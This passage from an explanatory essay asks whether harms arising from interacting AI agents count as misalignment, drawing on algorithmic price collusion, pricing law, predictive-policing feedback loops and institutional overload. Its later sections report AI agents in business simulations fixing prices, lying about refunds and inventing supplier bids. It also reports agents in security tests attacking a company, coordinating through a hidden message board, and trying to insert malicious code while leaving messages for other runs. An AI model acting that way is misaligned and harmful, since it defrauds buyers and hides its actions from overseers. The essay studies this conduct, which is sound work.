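Real markets have more sellers, changing demand and discounts that competitors can't see. New firms can also enter, and in the example a third shop charging 15 would take nearly all the customers. Researchers have tested some of these conditions. Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with three or four sellers than with two, but the amount was still substantial, and collusion persisted when costs or demand varied. Fish and colleagues got similar results with random fluctuations in the market, unequal demand and sellers that used different kinds of algorithm. The petrol stations are the best evidence that algorithms can raise prices in real markets, since their customers, competitors and costs were all real.

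Prices also depend on the learning method. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if both sellers use one common family of no-regret algorithms, prices in the simple two-shop market fall to the competitive level. Other methods keep prices high by accident. For example, two identical programs that always try the same prices at the same time never discover what undercutting would earn. So one algorithm's behaviour isn't enough to predict what pricing algorithms in general will do. But if one method earns a firm higher profits, the firm has a reason to keep it, whether or not anyone there understands why it works.

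The language models set prices above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tested, so their collusion did not depend on one particular wording. A firm that tested both prompts would probably keep the more profitable one. Fish and colleagues repeated the finding with GPT-5.2, so it is not limited to GPT-4, which is now an old model.

Pricing algorithms may also benefit buyers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that landlords who use pricing software respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, cartel members with better forecasts are more tempted to undercut one another when they expect high demand. The petrol study measured the net effect on margins in one industry, and that effect could differ elsewhere.

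### Is a profitable pricing agent aligned?

An agent that keeps the price at 20 rather than 10 serves its deployer well and helps move 1,000 a day from buyers to sellers. Unlike the agents on the shared service, which left their own users worse off, these agents benefit their deployers and harm buyers, whom neither agent represents. As before, whether they are misaligned depends on the alignment target. If the target is the deployer's profit, both agents meet it, and the failure is only in the market.

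Societies let firms pursue profit because they expect competition to turn that pursuit into low prices. When two profit-seeking agents stop competing, the market no longer provides the benefit that justified it, so the harm to buyers is more than the expected result of agents working for sellers. Economists can also calculate the competitive price before an experiment starts, which gives them a standard for the market that doesn't depend on the harm they later observe. And the experiments vary the arrangement while keeping the program the same, for instance by removing its memory. Pricing therefore comes closer than the consultancy or hiring studies to the kind of evidence needed to claim ecosystem-level misalignment.

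The pricing case fits less well with the definition of structural risk by Shah and colleagues, which excludes any harm that changing a single system could have prevented. In a market with two sellers, one agent that always priced near cost would bring prices down. The evidence from petrol stations suggests the same, since margins did not rise when only one of the two stations adopted the software. But the shop using that agent would earn almost nothing instead of 500 a day, so the only party able to change the agent has a strong financial reason not to.

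### What the law requires

US federal law does little about tacit collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and high prices alone don't prove an agreement. As the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains, someone who alleges a conspiracy in federal court must generally state facts that rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently, but sellers whose algorithms learned separately to charge high prices did act independently.

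The best-known litigation involves something closer to an agreement. The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a 2024 lawsuit in which the US Justice Department and several states alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and discouraged them from setting rents independently. If that is right, the landlords all sent their data to one company and got recommendations back, so they did not need to learn anything from one another's public prices.

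Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a monitor. The proposal included no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

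A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Some governments have continued with their own cases. The same court ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The settlements leave open the main legal question, which is how courts should judge shared pricing algorithms. Courts have disagreed about this in other cases, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that some judges would treat the algorithms as automatically illegal, while others would first weigh their actual effects on competition.

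Several states have passed their own laws. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, describes this as an algorithm that has two or more users and uses competitors' data. The data need not be private. An early draft would have banned algorithms that use competitors' private data, but legislators dropped that rule. The final text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025), forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that coercion doesn't require an agreement.

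New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rental housing. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it prohibits landlords from using software that performs a "coordinating function" to set rents. RealPage has challenged the law in court, arguing that it violates free speech. Connecticut has also restricted some tools that use competitors' data.

| Law | Where it applies | What the case must establish |
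|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Any industry | An agreement between sellers |
| California AB 325, conspiracy rule | Any industry, common pricing algorithms only | Use or distribution of the algorithm as part of a conspiracy |
| California AB 325, coercion rule | Any industry, common pricing algorithms only | Coercion to adopt a recommended price |
| New York rent law | Rental housing | A landlord's use of software with a "coordinating function" |

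AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If the two shops used the same vendor's algorithm, and it relied on each shop's prices to set the other's, a customer could sue with less evidence than a federal court would require, but would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win. If each shop had built its own software and the two programs had learned on their own to charge 20, AB 325's rules on common pricing algorithms would not apply.

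## How do deployers, users and institutions turn acceptable AI behaviour into harm?

The pricing agents set prices themselves, but often an AI system only produces a forecast or a letter, and any harm depends on what people and organisations do with it. They may act on a forecast in a way that changes the data used for the next one, or send an institution more letters than it can read. They may also remove a safeguard because their competitors have done so.

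### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where to send patrols. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so each suggestion affects the records used to make the next one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed that this feedback loop can end up sending every patrol to one neighbourhood, even if officers record crime honestly.

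They modelled the records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends its only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. In the simplest version, residents report nothing, so the records contain only what the officer finds.

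Suppose a larger department makes 1,000 patrols a month, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in either neighbourhood. By chance, A starts with 60 records and B with 40, so the department sends 600 patrols to A and 400 to B. On average, these find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, bringing the totals to 120 and 80. A therefore still gets 60 per cent of the patrols, although both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. Each month's new records have the same split on average, so they seem to confirm the old ones.

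The error grows if crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol has a 20 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and a 10 per cent chance in B, and both start with 50 records. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would send two-thirds of them to A.

| Month | Patrols in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | A's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500, 500 | 100, 50 | 60% |
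| 2 | 600, 400 | 120, 40 | 66% |
| 3 | 659, 341 | 132, 34 | 70% |
| 12 | 818, 182 | 164, 18 | 82% |

A's share passes two-thirds in the third month and 90 per cent in the fourth year, and keeps rising towards 100. A's higher crime rate in effect enters the records twice, because each patrol there finds more crime and A also gets more patrols.

Ensign and colleagues proved that the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference in crime rates. But with rates of 10 and 11 per cent and 50 records each at the start, the neighbourhood with more crime would take over a century to get even two-thirds of the patrols. The loop matters in practice when the difference is large or when the software soon stops using old records.

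The researchers also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of expiring per round. Estimates of drug use implied that one of two neighbourhoods should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but it ended up getting all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, since people can report crimes where there are no patrols. If reports are accurate and count as much as police discoveries, the paper's formula gives the same neighbourhood about 60 per cent of the patrols. However, when the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program, its forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with reports included.

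Their remedy is to discard some of the records. The department keeps each crime found in A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and each crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. In the second month of the example, it would keep 40 per cent of A's 120 crimes and 60 per cent of B's 40, leaving 48 and 24, the correct ratio of two to one. This changes the program's input but not the program, so the same software does harm under one way of keeping records and not under another. A claim about the ecosystem needs this kind of comparison to support it.

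These results all come from models, and the evidence about real cities is less clear. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing software with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever simple statistics show high crime. Over 300 simulated days in Baltimore, both developed feedback loops. The software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had found elsewhere.

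Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised field trial in which either software or human analysts chose the day's patrol areas. The trial found no significant difference between the two in the racial makeup of arrests, but it did not test how long-term use of the software affects patrols. None of these studies measured a runaway loop in a working police force.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

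Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning, which had mostly assumed that a model has no effect on its data. A performative prediction can make itself more accurate or less accurate. In a review of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. But when a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and the prediction turns out wrong.

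Developers usually retrain a model when its predictions no longer match events, but this can make things worse if the model is performative, meaning that its predictions influence the events it predicts. Suppose a lender charges more interest when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. If the model predicts a default rate of p, the actual rate is 5 per cent plus 0.8p. When the model predicts 5 per cent, 9 per cent of borrowers default. The lender retrains the model to predict 9 per cent and raises its interest rates, and 12.2 per cent default. With further retraining, both the forecast and the default rate rise towards 25 per cent, where the forecast is correct because 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25.

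Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this *performatively stable*, which means that no other model would better fit the data it produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that predictions do not affect outcomes too strongly. In the example, raising the forecast by one point raises the default rate by only 0.8 points, so retraining converges.

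The lender's model looks best at 25 per cent, when it does the most damage. It looked worst at the start, when far fewer people defaulted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate forecasts can always be found, even when forecasts affect events. He also showed that these forecasts may be undesirable and, in the worst case, explain none of the differences between people's outcomes. How often lenders or schools are in this position depends on how strongly people react to predictions.

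AI systems may also change what people want. Großmann suggests that long contact with them could make society more willing to accept AI systems acting on their own. An assistant could then count as aligned because people's values had moved towards its behaviour. There is some evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study of 900 people in which GPT-4 argued for a position. When it had a person's demographic details, the odds that they agreed were over 80 per cent higher. The effect would feed back if developers trained later systems on the opinions that earlier ones had changed, but this is still a forecast.

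### When asking costs almost nothing

The council's hardship fund failed because too many letters arrived, without any feedback of this kind. Like Großmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that public bodies in general depend on the effort that writing to them used to take. They add that many agencies must by law process whatever they receive, so staff cannot ignore the excess. Each person does better by sending more, and everyone then waits longer, as with the agents on the shared online service.

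Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better alignment would not prevent the overload, because the submissions need not be false, biased or against any developer's policy. They are right if alignment means serving each user. An assistant designed to serve all the applicants might advise some users not to apply, but it would need information on how long the queue was and who else was in it. Pieces of help that each look harmless can also add up to a harmful task.

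The letters also become harder to interpret. Officials tend to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2026), a longer version of the argument, points out that this sign is no longer reliable once everyone can have AI write their letters. Checking that every sender is a real person would not make it reliable again.

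In their main example of an overwhelmed institution, which did not involve AI, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records after the 2020 US election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. The case shows how easily people can overload an office, and AI makes it easier still. Their best-known AI example is the automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in January 2024. But those calls were a fraud, so they do not show acceptable behaviour becoming harmful.

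Funding agencies and software projects have since received floods of submissions that did involve AI. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher. It had found that some researchers were submitting very large numbers of applications, apparently with the help of AI, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. In January 2026 the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Only about one in twenty reports in 2025 had described a real flaw.

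The NIH case is better evidence than the curl case that acceptable requests can overload an institution, although it is one agency's account of a small number of researchers. Most of the reports to curl were wrong, so a more accurate assistant would have prevented much of the trouble. A more capable assistant would not have helped the NIH, because reviewers need at least as long to assess a good application as a bad one.

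### Losing ground by holding back

A deployer that uses a well-behaved system can lose out to competitors that don't. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, some because their captains do not want to hurt the whales and some because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time, and expect AI agents to face the same choice with nobody to enforce the rules.

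The answer depends on how quickly the other captains change their minds. If, on each trip, one in ten of those who turned back last time decides to fish, fewer than half the fleet will turn back by the seventh trip. If the harbour fines the ten more than their catch was worth, the number who fish may fall instead. Bariach and Law say that agents lack the reputation, norms and law that give people a reason for restraint. Their deployers do have reputations and can pay fines, but these encourage restraint only if someone can trace an agent to the company or person behind it.

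The fleet is an analogy, and there is little direct evidence of competitors abandoning restraint. In one case, engineers disabled emergency braking on Uber's self-driving car, partly so that it would compare well with rivals. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that some developers will release models without safeguards because safeguards can make a product worse. It cites the French company Mistral, which released some models this way. Mistral said it did so to let users test and refine their own moderation, so the example shows that developers differ, but not that competition is the cause.

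Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, took the argument much further in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. "Multipolar" means there are many powerful actors and none is in charge. In one of Critch's stories, companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because it is faster and cheaper. Those that keep people in charge lose business. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and regulators can no longer follow what they do. Eventually their activity uses up resources people need to survive, such as drinking water and breathable air.

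Critch calls such a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*, because if one company stopped, another would take over its role. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had applied the same test to structural risk in general. Appealing to one company's conscience would therefore achieve little, but a rule that bound every company might work, since none would then lose business by obeying. Critch's story assumes that no such rule is adopted in time, and that the companies' owners do not or cannot tell their systems to stop. The essay describes how a catastrophe could happen and is not evidence that one is under way.

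*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version that does not need a sudden catastrophe. According to the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want because of the incentives they face, leaving people unable to command resources or influence events. The underlying idea is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came from automated companies.

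It might not disappear, though. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, where voters could still remove a government that neglected them. The argument is stronger if AI weakens several kinds of dependence at once, so that a state no longer needs people as workers, soldiers or officials. That would require far more automation than any of the overload cases did, and Kulveit and colleagues present it as a forecast.

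Chin and colleagues look to ordinary organisations to explain how acceptable AI behaviour becomes harmful. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An organisation contains smaller units with their own goals, and it stays in control only if those goals fit well enough with each other and with the organisation's. Suppose one department of a council uses an AI system to pay tenants' claims quickly, and another uses one to find reasons to demand the money back. Each system does what its department wants, but the council pays twice for the work and tenants cannot rely on the money.

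Under this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it or comes close to superhuman ability. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that such losses have long existed. Their framework describes how human organisations come to work against one another, but it does not establish that AI has made this more common.

### Can institutions adapt?

Many of these forecasts assume that institutions stay much as they are while AI changes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. That would leave time to write rules, build defences and keep people in charge, without relying on perfect models. Their newsletter article *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends mostly on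 where and how people use a model, which the model often cannot know. They therefore disagree with Critch about whether institutions will cope, and much less about whether aligning each model is enough.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet, but argue that AI is advancing too fast for that to be reassuring. Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions shape AI's effects, but replies that institutions also respond to new abilities and incentives in ways that can create new risks.

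Overload is hard to reconcile with the argument from slow adoption, because adopting AI slowly protects an organisation from mistakes by its own systems but not from the people who write to it. The council in the example had changed nothing when the number of letters it received rose tenfold. Overload depends on the gap between how fast the public adopts AI and how fast the institution does, and a cautious institution widens that gap.

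The NIH adapted by limiting each researcher to six applications a year, which works well because few need to send more. A similar limit would not help the hardship fund, where 2,000 tenants might each apply once. The council could make its form longer or charge a fee, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that such barriers favour people with time and money, and tenants in debt have little of either.

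The council could also use AI to sort the letters. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants have strong claims, and a filter passes 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Staff who can read 200 letters a month would get 360. A stricter filter that passed 80 per cent of the strong claims and 2 per cent of the others would send them 196, but they would never see the letters of 40 tenants with strong claims. A more accurate filter could send staff fewer letters and miss fewer strong claims. But it would also decide whose letters staff read, so applicants would have a reason to find out what gets a letter through.

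Some institutions could instead change how they gather public opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest online platforms where people vote on short statements, and panels of citizens chosen at random. Both are harder to flood than an open comment box, as long as organisers can confirm that each participant is a real person. These methods suit a council that wants to know what residents think about a new rule, but they do not help a tenant who needs a decision on her own case.

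Adaptation also requires an institution to notice its mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that hospitals, airlines and similar organisations stay safe by keeping ways to report, challenge and learn from errors, and that AI could weaken these. The paper proposes that safety reviews assess whether a system makes an institution better or worse at correcting itself. For example, if the council's staff never read the letters its filter rejects, the records will contain only the claims the filter passed and won't show the 40 tenants it wrongly rejected.

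## Is misalignment the right word, or does the fault still lie in the models?

People who disagree about the word "misalignment" often agree about the cases. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a property of a single system, but they still expect some harms that no change to one system would prevent. The choice of word matters because it suggests a remedy. If the council's queue shows that the assistants are misaligned, their developers should train better ones. If the fault lies in the arrangement, better training may not shorten the queue, and the council has to change how it runs the fund.

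### The case for a wider word

Evidence that a model is aligned is a good reason to release it only if that alignment holds once the model works among other systems. Großmann argues that developers would have to establish alignment again at every level, including where groups of agents interact with people and institutions. Suppose all the assistants agree to hold back weaker claims, and the council's queue disappears. The tenants they turned away may then write to a charity with even fewer staff, which a test of only the assistants and the fund would miss.

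Großmann would rather have developers and institutions watch for harm continuously and repair it quickly than have researchers try to align whole ecosystems. He thinks that setting a new target at each level only moves the problem upwards. His argument gives stronger support to the claim that aligned systems can fail together than to any particular name for that failure.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) extends the word "misalignment" to groups of agents. It describes alignment as a dynamic and social process, because agents keep adapting to one another after release. In its example, agents acting for a charity, two governments and a delivery company organise medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid delivered, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, and each government wants to put its own citizens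 first. The agents might settle on a plan that pleases both governments and leaves the worst-hit district until last. They would then be well aligned with one another, and their agreement would cause the harm, as it does when sellers collude.

Carichon and colleagues therefore propose a standard of "holistic alignment". An agent meets it if its objectives fit with those of the other agents, if it respects the variety of users' preferences and values, and if it ensures humanity's well-being. The standard still applies to individual agents. A group whose members all met it could hardly fail, so the definition almost rules out the case that interests Großmann, in which each agent is aligned but the group is not. It also requires more than a tenant's assistant could do. Carichon and colleagues accept that alignment in their sense means continually balancing tensions and will never be finished.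 They also warn that their predictions come from research on people and may not hold for AI agents.

A third account comes from economics, which has long studied what goes wrong when one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this to AI and finds three places where misalignment can arise:

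- objectives, when the system pursues an imperfect stand-in for what the principal wants;
- information, when the principal cannot tell what the system is doing or is able to do;
- principals, when the people who use the system or live with its effects want different things.

Progress on one aspect of alignment does not guarantee progress on the others. Each assistant in the hardship case has a suitable objective, and its user can read the letter it wrote. The problem is which principals the assistants served, since those that filled the queue did not work for the tenant who lost her flat.

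LaCroix concludes that a system is aligned only relative to somebody, and only to some degree. The useful question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and institutions have to keep answering it. On this view, the line between blaming the model and blaming the ecosystem seems less sharp, because the same letter is a success for one tenant and a failure for her neighbour. The view helps less when everyone's interests coincide, as in the driving experiment, where both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through.

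### A name for every bad outcome?

Großmann wants to judge a system only against a target set beforehand, because "misalignment" cannot be tested if it covers every bad outcome. A harmless outcome can also hide misalignment, since a badly misaligned system might do no harm through luck. This approach works for ecosystems too, if somebody has set a target. If the council had aimed from the start to answer within two weeks and to pay the strongest claims first, missing that target would be evidence of misalignment. Critics who choose a target after a tenant has lost her flat may have a fair complaint, but they have not tested whether the ecosystem was misaligned.

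In many ecosystems, nobody has the standing to set a target. Großmann considers a proposal to align AI with whatever principles a fair process would produce, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Such agreement is at least as hard to reach for a whole market as for one model. Kierans and colleagues offer another way to avoid hindsight, a score that researchers can calculate from people's stated goals before anything goes wrong. But the score measures how far goals conflict, so it cannot replace a target. They leave applying it to existing multi-agent simulations to future work.

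Critics can also point out that words for these harms already exist. "Externality" fits the shared online service well, because each agent's third request harmed the other users far more than it helped its own. It also suggests a remedy, a fee. It fits the driving experiment badly, since neither model gained anything by leaving the other in the ambulance's way. More generally, the word identifies who is harmed but not whether each system did what its developer had tested it to do. Smoke from a factory is an externality whether or not the factory works as its owners intended.

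"Governance failure" has the opposite gap. It points to a missing rule and whoever might have written one, but leaves out how the harm came about. It is also as open to hindsight as "misalignment", because after almost any harm someone can think of a rule that would have prevented it.

The wider use of "misalignment" is worth keeping for one situation, when every system meets its own target but together they miss a target somebody set for the whole. Neither of the other words identifies that situation, and a developer who relies on tests of single models needs to know about it. But "misalignment" also suggests that the people who train models should fix the problem, when a fee or a limit on applications may be cheaper and work better.

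### Would a fully aligned agent have cooperated?

Someone who blames the models can argue that the agents in these examples were never aligned enough. An agent that gave weight to everyone affected and could predict what the other agents would do would not have sent the third request. If so, group failures result from imperfect training and should become rarer as models improve.

Some of them have faded. Most groups running on Mythos 5 ended their sabotage in a truce, and Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps between single agents and organisations. In another case, conduct changed when a developer changed the training. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In one version, called the Arena, several models compete and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.7 and two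 other Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench. Anderson cites this as a case in which cartels, lies and threats all disappeared once Anthropic dropped the training.

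According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the new model no longer lied about refunds or tried to control its rivals, but it still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed prices with its competitors, charged about 34 per cent more for its main drinks and noted that "the collusion held perfectly". When it turned down a dishonest plan, it seemed to reason more about the risk of punishment than about ethics.

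Later models did not keep improving. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes other business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. But Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five runs of the Arena. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

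Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that by August 2026, newer models from three companies were coordinating prices in the simulation. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented supplier bids during the test.

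These results are evidence that the fault lies in the models. GPT-5.5 refused to collude in the same market in which Opus 4.8 agreed to, so the market did not force the models to collude. The agents that fixed prices were also misbehaving by their own standards, since Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal" and later in the same run considered proposing it. It is harder to judge how much the omitted training mattered, because Opus 4.8 surely differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and the explanation rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

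Opus 4.8 ended the year with $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, while Opus 4.7 had ended with $10,937. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being worse at resisting scammers and negotiating, skills that the omitted training had taught, rather than to its honesty. In the Arena, Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 and still finished behind it. The omitted training had taught both useful toughness and misconduct, and Anthropic was still working on how to separate them.

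The agents in two 2026 security incidents seem to have been misbehaving individually, so the incidents can't show that well-behaved agents can form a misbehaving group, as the ecosystem reading holds. In the first, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and exchanged methods through a hidden message board. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude agents in one of its tests tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and left messages for agents in other runs. Anderson thinks that OpenAI's agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and reasons similarly about the institute's test. The agents' influence on one another may have made things worse, since some of the OpenAI agents justified continuing because their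 peers were doing the same.

Better evidence comes from failures that no measurement of a single model would reveal. Three hiring systems that each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants might all reject the same people or entirely different people. A complete list of one system's mistakes would not show which, because that also depends on whom the other two wrongly reject.

If a defender of the purely model-based view replies that a fully aligned system would make no mistakes, or would find out about the other two and correct for them, then "fully aligned" just means "whatever would have prevented the harm". No failure could then count against the view, which is the same defect Großmann found in the loose use of "misalignment".

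A fairer standard is one a developer could check before release. A tenant's assistant might reasonably have to ask how long the queue is and tell its user. To do much more, it would need an accepted rule for deciding which of 2,000 tenants should wait, and the other assistants would have to follow the same rule. So the objection is right that agents could do more than they do, but to succeed they would need some things that have to come from outside them.

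### Can something without goals be misaligned?

Another objection is that only something with goals can be misaligned, and a market or a queue has none. LaCroix points out that AI systems have no inherent values either, because people program their objectives. A system can therefore be misaligned without having values of its own. Still, nobody gave the rental market an objective the way a developer gives one to a model.

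Some groups do have goals. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain when a group counts as an agent in its own right. Much of their argument relies on a puzzle called the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three officials decide whether to pay a tenant from the hardship fund. The rules allow a payment only if she cannot cover the arrears herself and the money would save her tenancy.

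| | She cannot cover the arrears | The money would save her tenancy | Pay her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the panel votes only on the two conditions, it will pay her even though two of its three members think it should not. If it votes only on the payment, it will refuse her and have no reason that a majority accepts.

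List and Pettit proved in 2002 that better voting rules cannot remove the problem in general. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives each member equal weight and settles every question by the same method. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This is why List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own, in a modest sense that involves no consciousness.

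To count as an agent on their account, a group needs something that represents how the world is, something that represents how it wants the world to be, and an ability to act to bring the world closer to what it wants. A company with a board, accounts and a strategy meets these conditions. One of the AI consultancies in the experiments by Shen and colleagues might also meet them, since it had a shared goal, a manager and a way of turning messages into a plan.

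A market does much less well. Prices carry information about what people want and what is scarce, and they tend to rise when goods run short, much as a thermostat turns up the heating. But a market has nothing like the thermostat's setting to represent the result it is supposed to reach, and it has no procedure for detecting and revising inconsistent results.

When Anthropic removed the private channel from its pricing game, the agents went on matching prices by reading a public board. Each seller had its own reason to keep prices up, and those separate goals explain the result without assuming that the market itself had a goal, although one would also expect a group with a goal to reach the same result by a new route.

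The complaint therefore defeats the boldest version of the ecosystem claim, at least for markets and queues, but not the version about joint outcomes. A mechanic can call a car's wheels misaligned when they point in different directions without assuming that the wheels have goals. The mechanic needs only the manufacturer's specification. A market can fail a specification in the same way if somebody outside it, such as a legislature, has said what it is for.

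### Changing the models, then the arrangement

Experiments can help separate the two kinds of fault by changing the models and the arrangement independently. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, did something close to this with simulated loan decisions. "Topology" here means who sees whose output, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision.

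The researchers made up 5,760 loan applications that covered every combination of features such as credit score, income, age and visa status. Four agents assessed each one, in the roles of consumer advocate, data scientist, compliance officer and risk manager. In one arrangement, a chain, each agent read the earlier opinions and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders with two of the models. In the other arrangement, a panel, each agent gave its opinion separately and a fifth agent, the judge, decided. The table shows the share of applications that each group approved.

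| Model | Chain, strictest order | Chain, most lenient order | Panel with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (small) | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (large) | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |

Reordering the same agents changed the approval rate by 59 points with the small model and by about 22 with the large one. A third model, tested in eight orders, varied about as much as the large Llama. If a lender wants the same application to get the same answer, this is a serious failure. Even with the large model, at least 1,250 of the 5,760 applications got a different decision in the strictest order than in the most lenient.

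Bajaj and colleagues' own figures show that safety depends on both the model and the arrangement, not on the arrangement alone as they conclude. Replacing the small model with the large one raised approvals by 35 points in the strictest order, but lowered them by 2 points in the most lenient order and by 17 on the panel. (The strictest order need not be the same for both models.) Because the model's effect depends on the arrangement around it, nobody can say how much the model matters in general.

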